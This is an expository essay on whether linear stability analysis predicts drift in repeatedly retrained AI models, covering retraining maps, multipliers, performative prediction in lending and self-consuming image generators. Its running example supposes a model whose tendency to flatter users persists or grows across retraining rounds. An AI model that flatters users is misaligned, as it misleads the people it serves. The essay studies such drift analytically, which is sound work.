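# Does linear stability analysis predict drift in repeatedly retrained AI models?

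## Retraining as a repeated map, and what the linear test says

Linear stability analysis predicts what happens to a system that starts slightly away from equilibrium. The analyst replaces the system near that equilibrium with a linear approximation and checks whether small displacements shrink or grow. Physicists and engineers have long used the method on fluids, lasers and power grids. It also applies to repeatedly retrained AI models, because each version depends on the one before.

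That dependence has two common sources. The first is data, because text and images from generative models end up on the web and then in the training sets of later models. Some developers also use synthetic data (training data that a model produced) on purpose. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give the example of Orca, a language model whose developers fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The second source is reward, because developers often train a model to score well on some measure of quality, and that measure may be based on people's reactions to earlier versions of the same model. Either way, an error in one version can pass into the next. A slight tendency to flatter the user, for instance, might fade, persist or grow over successive versions.

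Drift here means growing distance from the intended behaviour over rounds of retraining. Whether it happens depends on whether the loop returns to its resting state after a disturbance, and whether that resting state is the intended behaviour. Linear analysis addresses only the first condition, and a loop can reliably return to a resting state that the designers didn't want.

### The retraining map and its fixed points

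Put everything that retraining can change in a model into one long list of numbers, θ. For a neural network these are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One round of retraining takes the current list and produces a new one, and the rule that does this is the retraining map, G:

θ(next) = G(θ(now)).

For a generative model, G can look like this. The developer mixes real data with samples from the current model and picks the new parameters that make the mixture most probable. In symbols, the new θ is the one that maximises

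(average of log p_θ(x) over real data) + λ × (average of log p_θ(x) over the current model's samples),

where p_θ(x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the item x, and λ is the weight on synthetic data. With λ = 0 there is no loop at all. With λ = 1 real and synthetic data count equally. The real data in this formula is anchor data: it enters every round and does not depend on the current model. Wei and colleagues use this rule for a whole network of models, each of which may train on the others' output.

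A fixed point is a model θ* that one round of retraining leaves unchanged, so θ* = G(θ*). A loop has no fixed point if, for example, each round adds 0.01 to some quantity regardless of its value. For networks of models, it is hard enough to prove that a fixed point exists that Wei and colleagues assume one and study what happens near it.

Writing retraining as a map idealises it in two ways. Real training draws a finite sample and stops before it reaches the exact optimum, so the same starting model can lead to slightly different successors. Developers also change their recipe between versions. If G changes from round to round, checking each round's map separately isn't enough. Artzrouni's *On the Local Stability of Nonautonomous Difference Equations in Rⁿ* obtains stability conditions for this case by bounding products of the successive linear approximations. A small example shows why the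 products matter. Suppose odd rounds turn the pair (x, y) into (2y, 0), and even rounds turn it into (0, 2x). If either rule is repeated by itself, every pair becomes (0, 0) after two rounds. If the rules alternate, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0).

### Jacobian, multipliers and spectral radius

Suppose first that a single number x describes the model and becomes x' = G(x) after one round of retraining. If the model starts a small distance ε from a fixed point x*, one round moves it to G(x* + ε), which is approximately x* + G'(x*)ε, where G'(x*) is the slope of G at the fixed point. Each round therefore multiplies a small deviation by approximately that slope. If the slope is 0.5, a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.005 after one round and 0.0025 after two. If the slope is 1.05, the deviation grows by about 5% a round.

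With many numbers the slope becomes a table of slopes, the Jacobian J. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in next round's i-th number per small unit of change in this round's j-th number. Take a developer who tracks two tendencies of a model, flattery and wordiness, each measured as a deviation from the fixed point, and suppose that

- next flattery = 0.6 × flattery + 0.3 × wordiness,
- next wordiness = 0.2 × flattery + 0.5 × wordiness.

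After one round of retraining, a model that is 3 units too flattering and 2 units too wordy is 2.4 and 1.6 units off, so both deviations have been multiplied by 0.8. A model that is 1 unit too flattering and 1 unit too terse, (1, −1), becomes (0.3, −0.3), so both are multiplied by 0.3. These factors are the eigenvalues of J, called multipliers in this setting. Each one is the factor by which one round scales a small deviation in a particular direction.

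Other deviations are mixtures. For example, (4, 1) is (3, 2) plus (1, −1), and one round turns it into (2.4, 1.6) plus (0.3, −0.3), or (2.7, 1.3). After ten rounds, the part with multiplier 0.3 is almost zero, while about 11 per cent of the (3, 2) part is left. In the long run, the multiplier with the largest absolute value determines how the deviation changes, so the test uses only that absolute value, called the spectral radius. It uses absolute values because a multiplier of −0.5 also halves the deviation each round, while reversing its direction. Multipliers can also be complex, in which case the deviation spirals and the absolute value gives the change in size per round.

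A fixed point is linearly stable if its spectral radius is below one. A direction is neutral if its multiplier has absolute value one.

The full Jacobian J of a model with billions of parameters is too large to write out, but we can compute its spectral radius by repeatedly applying J to some direction and measuring how fast the result grows or shrinks. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) does this for an image classifier that updates its internal state many times before it answers, which is a loop inside one network and involves no retraining. Wei and colleagues instead bound the spectral radius. They build a much smaller matrix with one row per model, whose entries combine how strongly a model responds to synthetic data with how much of that data it takes from each other model. The spectral radius of this matrix is never less than that of the true Jacobian, so if it is below one, the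 fixed point attracts nearby starts. A value of one or more is inconclusive because the bound may be too loose.

### Continuous time and rounds

Most textbooks introduce linear stability with differential equations, where the state changes continuously and the criterion looks different from the one for repeated maps. Tuckerman (2026), in *Dynamical Systems*, works through equations of the form dx/dt = μ − x². With μ = 1, the fixed points are x = 1 and x = −1, where 1 − x² = 0. Substituting x = 1 + ε gives dε/dt = 1 − (1 + 2ε + ε²) = −2ε − ε². For small ε, the ε² term is negligible, so ε decays like e^(−2t) and x = 1 is stable. The same expansion at x = −1 gives +2ε, so deviations there grow. With several variables, a fixed point is linearly stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part.

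For rounds of retraining, the linear test compares the size of the multiplier, which is the map's slope at a fixed point, with one instead of zero. For example, the map x' = x² has fixed points at 0 and 1, and its slope is 2x. At 0 the multiplier is 0, so nearby values converge rapidly to the fixed point. At 1 the multiplier is 2, so nearby values move away: 0.9 goes to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43, and 1.1 goes to 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14.

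The two criteria are equivalent once growth rates are converted to multipliers. If someone observes a continuous process only at intervals of length t, a deviation with growth rate s changes by the factor e^(st) between observations, a relation that *Local Stability* (2017), a chapter of the online textbook ChaosBook, uses to define its multipliers. For example, a rate of −2 observed once per unit of time gives a multiplier of about 0.14. Negative real parts correspond to multipliers with absolute value below one, and a real part of zero corresponds to an absolute value of exactly one. Applying the criterion for rates to multipliers can give the wrong answer, though. A multiplier of 0.5 is stable even though it is positive, and a multiplier of −3 is unstable even though it is negative, because every round overshoots the fixed point and lands three times as far away on the other side.

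### What the theorems prove

The analysis so far has ignored the nonlinear terms. For two of the three possible outcomes, this provably doesn't change the conclusion.

Rauch, in *Asymptotic Stability by Linearization*, proves the stable half of the linear test. Suppose G is a continuously differentiable map (its slopes exist and vary without jumps) on a finite-dimensional space, and every multiplier at the fixed point has absolute value strictly below one. Then the fixed point is asymptotically stable, meaning that models that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. The proof first chooses a measure of distance under which the linear approximation multiplies the size of every deviation by at most some a < 1. Because the slopes vary continuously, the same bound holds within some small radius r of the fixed point. Adding up the slopes along the straight line from the fixed point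 to the starting model then shows that one round multiplies the model's distance from the fixed point by at most a, and n rounds by at most aⁿ.

The choice of distance matters when reading a training log, because a deviation measured in ordinary distance may grow before it shrinks, an effect known as transient growth. The theorem guarantees that deviations within some radius r eventually die out, but it doesn't specify the size of r, which could be tiny.

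"Stay close" is a separate requirement from "converge". Swift (2023), in *Iterated Maps*, gives a map that halves negative numbers, doubles numbers from 0 up to 1, and flips the sign of numbers from 1 upwards. Every start ends at 0. But a start at 0.001 doubles ten times, to 1.024, before it flips and begins to shrink. A retraining loop of that kind would make its error a thousand times worse on the way home, and few people would call it stable. (The map jumps at 1, and its slope just above 0 is 2, so it is no counterexample to Rauch's theorem.)

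*Discrete Counter Part of Proposition 6.2.1* (2025), a course handout from Ohio State University, gives the instability half of the linear test. If the map is continuously differentiable and at least one multiplier exceeds one in absolute value, the fixed point is unstable, meaning that some models that start arbitrarily close to it move away. The argument splits a deviation into an expanding part, in the directions whose multipliers exceed one in absolute value, and the rest. If the expanding part starts out larger, the difference in size between the two parts grows by at least a fixed factor every round while the model is near the fixed point, so the model eventually moves away.

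A fixed point can be unstable in this sense even when the drift is quite modest. For the map x' = 1.05x − x³, the multiplier at 0 is 1.05, so 0 is unstable and a start at 0.01 grows. But it settles near 0.22, where the cubic term cancels the five per cent growth and the local multiplier is 0.9. The linear test at 0 detects the initial growth but can't predict where it ends.

### Where linear stability falls short

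The remaining outcome is a spectral radius of exactly one, and there the linear approximation settles nothing. Compare

x' = x + x³ and x' = x − x³.

Both maps have a fixed point at 0 with multiplier 1. With the plus sign, a deviation that starts at 0.1 grows slowly, passes 1 after a little over fifty rounds, and then grows extremely fast. With the minus sign, the same deviation shrinks very slowly, to about 0.07 after fifty rounds and 0.007 after ten thousand. The difference comes entirely from the cubic term, which the linear approximation omits. Tuckerman treats the continuous-time version, in which the sign of the cubic term determines whether a state that loses stability is replaced by stable states nearby or by none.

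Swift writes that "anything can happen" when the multiplier is 1 or −1, and gives the example x' = x + x³ sin(1/x), with 0 as a fixed point. The sine vanishes at infinitely many points arbitrarily close to 0, and each of them is also a fixed point, so a small deviation gets stuck nearby instead of returning or escaping. In a real loop, sampling noise can also push the model along a neutral direction, and nothing pulls it back.

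One might hope that a spectral radius comfortably below one avoids all this. It does for small enough deviations, but the number carries no information about how small. Consider

x' = 0.5x + x².

At 0 the multiplier is 0.5, so small errors halve each round. But x = 0.5 is also a fixed point, with multiplier 1.5. A loop that starts at 0.49 returns to 0, while one that starts at 0.51 grows without bound. A loop that starts below −1 also grows without bound, because it lands above 0.5 after one round. A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the loop returns to it, so the basin of 0 is the interval from −1 to 0.5. Replacing x² with 100x² leaves the multiplier at 0 unchanged but moves the upper edge of the basin from 0.5 to 0.005. A large enough coefficient can make the basin arbitrarily small without changing the result of the linear test.

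*How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) describes the same failure in a simple model of the Amazon. Forest cover C grows at the rate r(1 − C)C − mC while it exceeds a critical threshold. Below the threshold, trees only die, at the rate mC. The forest is in equilibrium at C = 1 − m/r, where the linear coefficient is m − r. With r = 1 and m = 0.2, equilibrium cover is 80 per cent and the coefficient is −0.8. As the climate dries, the threshold rises, say from 10 per cent cover to 70. The forest could once recover from losing almost 70 percentage points of cover, but now it can recover only from losses of less than 10. The coefficient stays at −0.8 throughout, so measuring how fast the forest recovers from small disturbances would not reveal the change.

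They propose measuring the basin directly by drawing many starting points at random, running the system from each, and counting the fraction that returns. With 500 starts, the standard error is below 0.023. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, add the minimal critical shock, the smallest displacement from which the system fails to return. In the example above, this is 0.5, or 0.005 with the larger coefficient. These measures take little compute for a toy equation, but for a large AI model each starting point would need its own long series of training runs, which makes it strongly tempting to use the linear test instead.

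Some fields use "linearly stable", or "spectrally stable", in a weaker sense, to mean that no small deviation grows exponentially in the linear approximation. This allows neutral directions, which a spectral radius strictly below one rules out. *Attractors of Hamiltonian nonlinear partial differential equations* (2022) calls this the "weakest" type of stability. The term is usually used this way for solitary waves, humps that keep their shape over time, in the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a basic model in optics and water-wave theory.

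The weak definition makes sense there because the equation has no friction, and its linear approximation is symmetric in such a way that every eigenvalue s is paired with −s. Every decaying direction therefore comes with a growing one, and the best possible case is that all eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis. *Spectra of Linearized Operators for NLS Solitary Waves*, by Chang, Gustafson and colleagues, describes what this means for the simplest such wave, the ground state. Its stability depends on an exponent p that controls the nonlinear term, with a critical value of p = 1 + 4/n in n space dimensions. Below the critical value, all eigenvalues are imaginary and the wave is stable, up to shifts in its position and phase. Above it, some eigenvalue has a positive real part and the wave is unstable. Exactly at the critical value, the wave is unstable even though all eigenvalues are still imaginary.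 In terms of training rounds, imaginary eigenvalues correspond to multipliers with absolute value one, a case the theorems for maps don't cover. So anyone assessing a claim that a training loop is "linearly stable" needs to check which definition it uses.

### An error that comes back every round

The theorems concern a retraining loop that is pushed off its fixed point once. For example, a bad batch of data might make one version of the model slightly too flattering, while every later round of training is sound. An initial deviation e becomes about Jᵗe after t rounds, which shrinks toward zero if the spectral radius of J is below one.

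Many faults in training do not work like that. Misspecification is a difference between what training rewards or fits and what its designers intended, and it is often part of the procedure. If raters slightly prefer flattering answers, they prefer them in every round. Let x now stand for the deviation from the intended behaviour, and let b be the push that each round adds. Then, to a first approximation,

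x' = Jx + b.

With b = 0 the intended behaviour, x = 0, is a fixed point. With any other b it no longer is. To find the new fixed point x̂, set x' = x:

x̂ = Jx̂ + b, so (I − J)x̂ = b, so x̂ = (I − J)⁻¹b,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The last step works as long as no multiplier equals exactly 1. Subtracting x̂ from both sides of the loop gives x' − x̂ = J(x − x̂), as *Equilibrium Points*, a set of lecture notes from Queen's University in Canada, also derives. Deviations from the new fixed point therefore obey the old Jacobian. The push b has dropped out, the spectral radius is what it was before, and a loop that passed the linear test without the misspecification passes it equally well with it. It just converges to x̂ instead of to the intended behaviour.

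For a single number x, the loop is x' = ax + b, where b is the push added in every round, and the new fixed point is b/(1 − a). The table compares a one-off error of 0.01 with a recurring push of 0.01 for four values of the multiplier a. The loops with a recurring push start at the intended behaviour, x = 0.

| Multiplier a | One-off error of 0.01, after 100 rounds | Push of 0.01 every round, after 10 rounds | Push of 0.01 every round, after 100 rounds | Long-run value with the push |
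|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | grows by 0.01 a round |
| 1.05 | 1.3 | 0.126 | 26 | grows without limit |

With a = 0.5, the recurring error does little harm because it levels off at twice the size of a single push. With a = 0.99, the loop is still linearly stable, but the error levels off at a hundred times the push. The error grows linearly at a = 1 and exponentially at a = 1.05, where x reaches about 26 after 100 rounds. In that last case there is still a fixed point, b/(1 − a) = −0.2, but the loop moves away from it.

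In the column for ten rounds, the loops with a = 0.99, 1 and 1.05 stand at 0.096, 0.10 and 0.126, close enough that a little measurement noise would hide the difference. Yet the first will level off at 1, the second will climb steadily without limit, and the third will grow exponentially. These cases are hard to tell apart from experience, because few developers have put a model through even ten full rounds of the same procedure.

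The shift in the fixed point also depends on more than the spectral radius. A multiplier of −0.99 has the same absolute value as 0.99, but with it a repeated push of 0.01 shifts the fixed point by only 0.01/1.99, about 0.005, because successive pushes nearly cancel. When a model has several tendencies, a push in one can also shift another. In the example of flattery and wordiness, a push of 0.01 towards flattery alone, repeated every round, leaves the model about 0.036 units too flattering and 0.014 units too wordy.

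The formula is exact only for a linear loop. In a nonlinear loop it gives a first approximation for small b, and showing how the true fixed point moves requires a separate proof. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) gives such a proof for generators that learn from outputs people have selected. If the reward behind the selection is slightly wrong, the loop converges to a shifted fixed point, and the shift varies continuously with the error in the reward. The shift therefore vanishes as the error does, but continuity alone doesn't guarantee that it is small compared with the error. In the scalar loop with a = 0.99, the shift is also continuous in b, yet it is much larger than b.

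A recurring push can also occur without a mistaken rater. Suppose two models are meant to stay different. The first model's real data average 0 on some scale and the second's average 1, and each model trains half on its own real data and half on the other's output. If each model reproduces the average of its training mixture perfectly, the first model's next average is half the second's current one, and the second's next average is 0.5 plus half the first's. The multipliers are 0.5 and −0.5, so the loop is linearly stable by a wide margin. From any starting point, the averages settle at 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves the models only a third as far apart as their real data. This is a simple case of a general result from Wei and colleagues, who show that when models with different real data train on one another's output, the models they would have become separately are generally not a fixed point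 of the joint loop.

Comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal a shift of this kind, because successive versions are identical once the loop has settled. Detecting the distance from the intended behaviour requires a reference that the loop did not produce.

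## Predictors that change the data they are retrained on

A bank trains a model to predict how likely loan applicants are to default. Applicants whom the model rates as risky pay more interest, and the extra cost pushes some of them into default. When the bank retrains the model, the new data include defaults that the old predictions helped cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative and proves a condition that guarantees that repeated retraining converges. The retraining map here is simple enough to compare the linear test with how retraining behaves from every starting point.

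### Why retraining contracts

Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly that model does on a data item z. The bank deploys θ, collects data from D(θ), and fits the best model to them. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. Its retraining map is

G(θ) = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; φ) over data z from D(θ).

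A fixed point of this map is a "performatively stable" model, one that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Whether the loop gets there depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the world reacts. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
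- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. As a function of θ, the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ, so its slope at a distance d from the minimum is at least γd.
- The smoothness β limits how much the data matter to the fit. If a data item moves by one unit, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β. (The theorem also assumes the same limit for changes in θ.)

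The proof compares two models, θ₁ and θ₂, and asks how far apart their successors are. Call that distance d. Each successor sits at the minimum of its own average-loss curve. At G(θ₂), the second curve therefore has slope zero, while the first curve has its minimum a distance d away and so has a slope of at least γd. The two slopes differ by at least γd at this point. But both curves average the same loss, over data distributions that are at most ε‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ apart, so smoothness limits the difference in slope to β times that. Hence γd ≤ βε‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, or

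‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

If εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that ratio. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one stable point and that retraining converges to it from any starting model. Shrinking the initial error a hundredfold takes at most seven rounds if the ratio is 0.5, and at most 44 if it is 0.9.

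This is a much stronger conclusion than the linear test can give. Wei and colleagues had to assume that their networks of generators have a fixed point, but here the theorem proves that a fixed point exists. Its basin of attraction is the whole parameter space, and the ordinary distance to it shrinks in every round, so transient growth can't occur.

However, εβ/γ is a worst-case bound, so a loop can fail the condition and still be stable. Suppose a model predicts two quantities, and the outcomes follow the earlier rule that turns (x, y) into (2y, 0). With squared error, the condition is ε < 1. Here ε = 2, but both multipliers are 0 and the loop settles after two rounds.

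Perdomo and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation based on 18,357 loan records with ten features each. Simulated applicants could adjust three of the features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged when these adjustments were small (small ε) but not when they were large. When the simulated bank took a single small training step each round instead of refitting completely, the loop still converged for small ε, although none of the values tried met the condition that guarantees convergence for that method.

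### A worked case

Suppose the bank predicts a single number θ, the share of borrowers in some group who will default. Without any predictions the share would be m, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε percentage points of actual defaults. The outcome is then m + εθ. Under squared error, (outcome − prediction)², the best prediction is simply the outcome, so

θ' = m + εθ.

For this loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. Because ε is also the multiplier, the theorem and the linear test agree exactly.

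With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, a bank that first predicts a default rate of 5 per cent observes 7.5 per cent, retrains, and then observes 8.75 per cent. With further retraining, the predicted and observed rates settle at 10 per cent, where the predictions are accurate but cause half of the defaults.

With ε = 0.9, the stable prediction is 50 per cent. If the bank's records overstate defaults by one percentage point in every round, m is effectively 0.06, and the stable prediction rises to 0.06/0.1, or 60 per cent. An error of 0.01 in m therefore produces an error of 0.1 in the prediction.

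An audit that compared predictions with correctly counted defaults would have trouble finding the fault. At a prediction of 60 per cent, the true default share is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 59 per cent, so the auditor would find a gap of one percentage point, even though the fault has raised actual defaults by nine points, from 50 per cent.

Perdomo and colleagues use the same loop, with m = 1, to show that the threshold is tight, meaning that no weaker condition on ε, β and γ alone could guarantee convergence for every problem. At ε = 1 no stable point exists, and above 1 a stable point exists but the loop moves away from it. A real default share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the bank's loop would eventually hit a limit that the formula leaves out. A loop beyond the threshold need not diverge, as the example with two quantities shows.

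The theorem also assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution D(θ) each round. With a finite sample, convergence is guaranteed only to a small neighbourhood of the stable point, and only if ε < γ/(2β), half the original threshold. The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is little help in planning when the data have many features.

### Oscillation and chaos

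Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. Suppose the prediction θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ and so not strongly convex. If the current θ is positive, the outcome is too, and the best response is −1. The next best response is 1, and retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever. There is a fixed point at θ = 0, but the retraining map is discontinuous there, so it has no Jacobian and the linear test can't be applied.

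A jump in people's behaviour can do the same. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and is wrong by the maximum amount every time. A constant prediction of one half would have a quarter of the squared error, but it isn't a fixed point because this loop has none.

Neural networks violate strong convexity as a matter of course, since their loss is not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, try to get around this by working with predictions. People mostly respond to what a model predicts and never see its parameters, and common losses are convex in the prediction. They first show that this change isn't enough by itself. Their counterexample is a model with a single parameter θ that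 enters through the function tanh, a common ingredient of neural networks. Writing u for tanh(θ) + 2, one round of retraining gives

u' = 3.75/u.

If u starts at 1.5, it goes to 2.5, then back to 1.5, and keeps alternating. This happens at every sensitivity ε, including values far below any threshold. The fixed point is at u = √3.75, about 1.94, and the slope there is −3.75/u² = −1, so the linear test can't decide the case. Under the full map, two rounds return u exactly to where it was, so deviations near the fixed point neither shrink nor grow. The example comes from a paper on neural networks, but nobody trained a network to produce it, so it is weak evidence that real networks would oscillate.

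Mofakhami and colleagues recover convergence by using a stricter measure of how much the data change in response to the model. Earth mover's distance is small when a distribution shifts slightly, even if the new data points never occurred before. The χ² divergence instead compares the probabilities of each data point under the two distributions, and it is infinite if one distribution contains points that have zero probability under the other. If the data respond weakly enough by this measure, retraining is a contraction in the space of predictions. If the network is also flexible enough to approximate the ideal predictor, repeated retraining brings it close to a stable predictor, with an error that depends on the quality of the approximation. A network with six hidden units behaved as predicted on simulated credit applications.

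Overshooting can also cause oscillation. A traffic forecast of a clear road attracts drivers and makes the road busy, so the outcome moves against the prediction. Suppose the outcome is m − Lθ, where θ is the prediction and L measures its influence. Complete retraining multiplies the deviation from the fixed point by −L each round, so if L is above 1, every round overshoots by more than the last. Slow enough learning prevents this without changing the fixed point. If each round moves the model only a fraction s of the way to the new best fit, the multiplier becomes 1 − s(1 + L), which is stable for any s below 2/(1 + L). With L = 14, s has to stay below about 0.13.

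Slower learning does not stop the drift when predictions reinforce themselves too strongly. In the bank's loop with ε = 1.1, moving only a fraction s of the way to the newly fitted value at each retraining gives a multiplier of 1 + 0.1s. This is above one for every positive s, so a smaller s only slows the drift.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several models that predict the same outcome and jointly influence it, like hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. Here too, the outcome moves in the opposite direction to the predictions. Each model divides a total weight of one among its features and adjusts the weights every round at a learning rate η. Piliouras and Yu prove that the models converge to the stable point if η is small enough and mild technical conditions hold. In this set-up, the stable point also minimises the models' total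 loss.

With two features and identical models, the weight p on the first feature follows

p' = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(a(p − v))),

where v is the stable weight and a grows with both the learning rate and the combined influence L. The multiplier at v works out to 1 − a·v(1 − v). In their simulation v = 0.7 and a = 20η(1 + L). With L = 14, the multiplier passes −1 at a learning rate of about 0.032. At η = 0.05 it is −2.15, and a model that starts at 0.2 goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 without ever settling. The erratic behaviour persisted when the models estimated their updates from noisy samples.

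Piliouras and Yu prove that this is chaos in a formal sense. There are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. For any fixed learning rate, however small, chaos sets in once the models' combined influence is large enough, whether it comes from one very influential model or from many models with a little influence each. Linear analysis correctly predicts the learning rate at which the stable point becomes unstable, but it doesn't predict whether the loop will then alternate between two values or become chaotic.

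### The stable point can be the worst choice

To judge whether a stable point is worth reaching, Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of θ as its average loss over D(θ), the data that appear when θ is in use. This is the loss a designer incurs after deploying θ. A stable model minimises the loss on the data that appear when it is in use, with those data held fixed, while an optimal model minimises the performative risk, which includes the model's effect on the data.

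The stable and optimal models differ even in mild cases. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where x is a visible feature equal to 1 or −1, and a model predicts ½ + θx. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these are about 0.14 and 0.25. The optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias because more extreme predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. By analogy, a lender could improve its accuracy by making doubtful borrowers more certain to default, so the optimal behaviour isn't necessarily the intended one either.

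Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how bad the stable point can be. In their example, the data are z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Here θ could be how strongly a platform promotes one side of a debate, with negative values promoting the other side, and z could be the audience's appetite for the first side. Promotion lowers the loss by βθz and raises it by (γ/2)θ², and the appetite grows with promotion.

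When β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ ranges from −10 to 10, the appetite for a given θ is 0.75θ. The best response to that appetite is also 0.75θ, so the retraining map is θ' = 0.75θ. Its only stable point is 0, with multiplier 0.75, and retraining converges there from every starting value. But the performative risk is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available.

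For example, suppose the loop starts at θ = 10, where the loss is −25, the lowest possible for a deployed θ. On the data collected at θ = 10, θ = 7.5 would have a loss of −28.1, so retraining selects it. Once the platform deploys θ = 7.5, the audience's appetite falls and the loss is −14.1. The next round moves θ to about 5.6, with a loss of −7.9 after deployment. Each round lowers the loss on the data already collected but raises it once the new θ is deployed.

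Miller and colleagues can make the gap between the stable loss and the optimal loss as large as they like by widening the range of θ. Their construction works whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the upper half of the range in which retraining provably converges.

This is a more serious problem than a recurring training fault for anyone inferring that a stable loop will behave as intended. In the bank's loop, the problem arose only because someone miscounted defaults. Here the loss is the one the designer cares about, the data are accurate and there is no recurring push. A model that starts at the designer's optimum still drifts away from it every round, because the loop is stable. If the multiplier were above one, a model at θ = 10 would stay there, at the edge of the permitted range.

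The inference needs a separate argument that the stable point lies near the intended behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues supply one for some problems by proving that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is now the most the loss can change when a data item moves by one unit. The bound is useful if the loss depends only weakly on the data. In the platform example, L is 10 and the bound is 15, but the optimum is 10 from the stable point and no permitted model is further away, so the bound doesn't exclude any of them. Miller and colleagues also prove that when ε is below γ/(2β), and given a further condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is bowl-shaped. A stable point then can't be at the top of a hill, although it may still not be at the minimum.

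### Where the theory stands

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys about half a decade of follow-up work. Researchers have extended the convergence results to noisy training, several competing models and some non-convex losses, though in the last case the guarantee usually weakens to approximate stability. The survey confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

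One extension covers populations that react slowly. Suppose that only a tenth of borrowers adjust to the latest model in each round, while the rest behave as before. In the worked case with ε = 0.5, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the stable point does not change. A bank would see very small changes in the first few rounds and might conclude that its predictions barely affect defaults, although in the long run they double the default rate.

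In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) add anchor data, which the model's predictions don't affect, to each round of retraining. If anchor data make up a share α of every round, the contraction factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. For a bank with ε = 1.2 and β = γ, retraining diverges, but if a quarter of its data come from borrowers its predictions don't affect, the factor falls to 0.9 and retraining converges.

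Anchor data also help determine where the loop converges, and they can change over time. Lee and Zrnic bound how far the stable point shifts when they do, and the bound grows as the contraction factor approaches one. In the bank's case, if the default rate among the unaffected borrowers rises by one percentage point, the stable prediction rises by 2.5 points. In their simulations with credit records, a larger share of anchor data kept the loop closer to its stable points when those data stayed fixed, but farther from them when the data jumped at random every round, because each retraining moved the model toward the previous round's stable point.

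These results concern stable points, and retraining on more anchor data does not make a stable point optimal. To approach the optimum, Lee and Zrnic use algorithms that deploy slightly altered models and measure how the loss changes. They describe their assumptions about the loss and the data as "still fairly restrictive".

The larger gap is empirical. Most experiments in the field take a fixed dataset and add an invented rule for how people react, so the experimenter chooses ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built D(θ) by deploying a series of models and recording the data each one produced. This would be slow because borrowers may take years to change their finances, and it could be expensive or unethical. Without such measurements, a developer can't tell whether a deployed predictor's multiplier is 0.5, 0.95 or above one.

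## Image generators retrained on a mix of real and generated data

An image generator makes new training data on demand, whereas a bank must wait for borrowers to react to its predictions before it can retrain on the effects. Researchers can therefore run the whole loop with an image generator and compare the outcome with the linear test. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved a stability theorem for such loops and then retrained several generators for twenty rounds.

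### A fixed point that synthetic data does not move

Their loop follows the rule from the first section. It uses λ synthetic images for every real one, so real images make up 1/(1 + λ) of the data. Each refit starts from the previous model and moves to the nearest local optimum, as in fine-tuning.

Suppose for now that both kinds of data are unlimited, and let θ* be the model that fits the real data best. Then θ* is a fixed point for every λ. The real-data part of the objective peaks at θ* by definition. The synthetic part peaks there too, because no model assigns a higher average log-probability to samples from θ* than θ* itself does. Retraining therefore has a fixed point that is as close to the real data as this type of model can get. Bertrand and colleagues write ε for the remaining earth mover's distance between the real data and the data θ* generates (in the previous section, ε was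 the sensitivity of the data to the model).

Their theorem makes two assumptions about the neighbourhood of θ*. The average log-likelihood of the real data must curve downward in every direction, at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −α. And when an image moves by one unit, its contribution to the curvature may change by at most L. Because the model's samples are a distance ε from the real data, the curvature on synthetic images then differs from the curvature on real ones by at most Lε. The theorem says that θ* is linearly stable if

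λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

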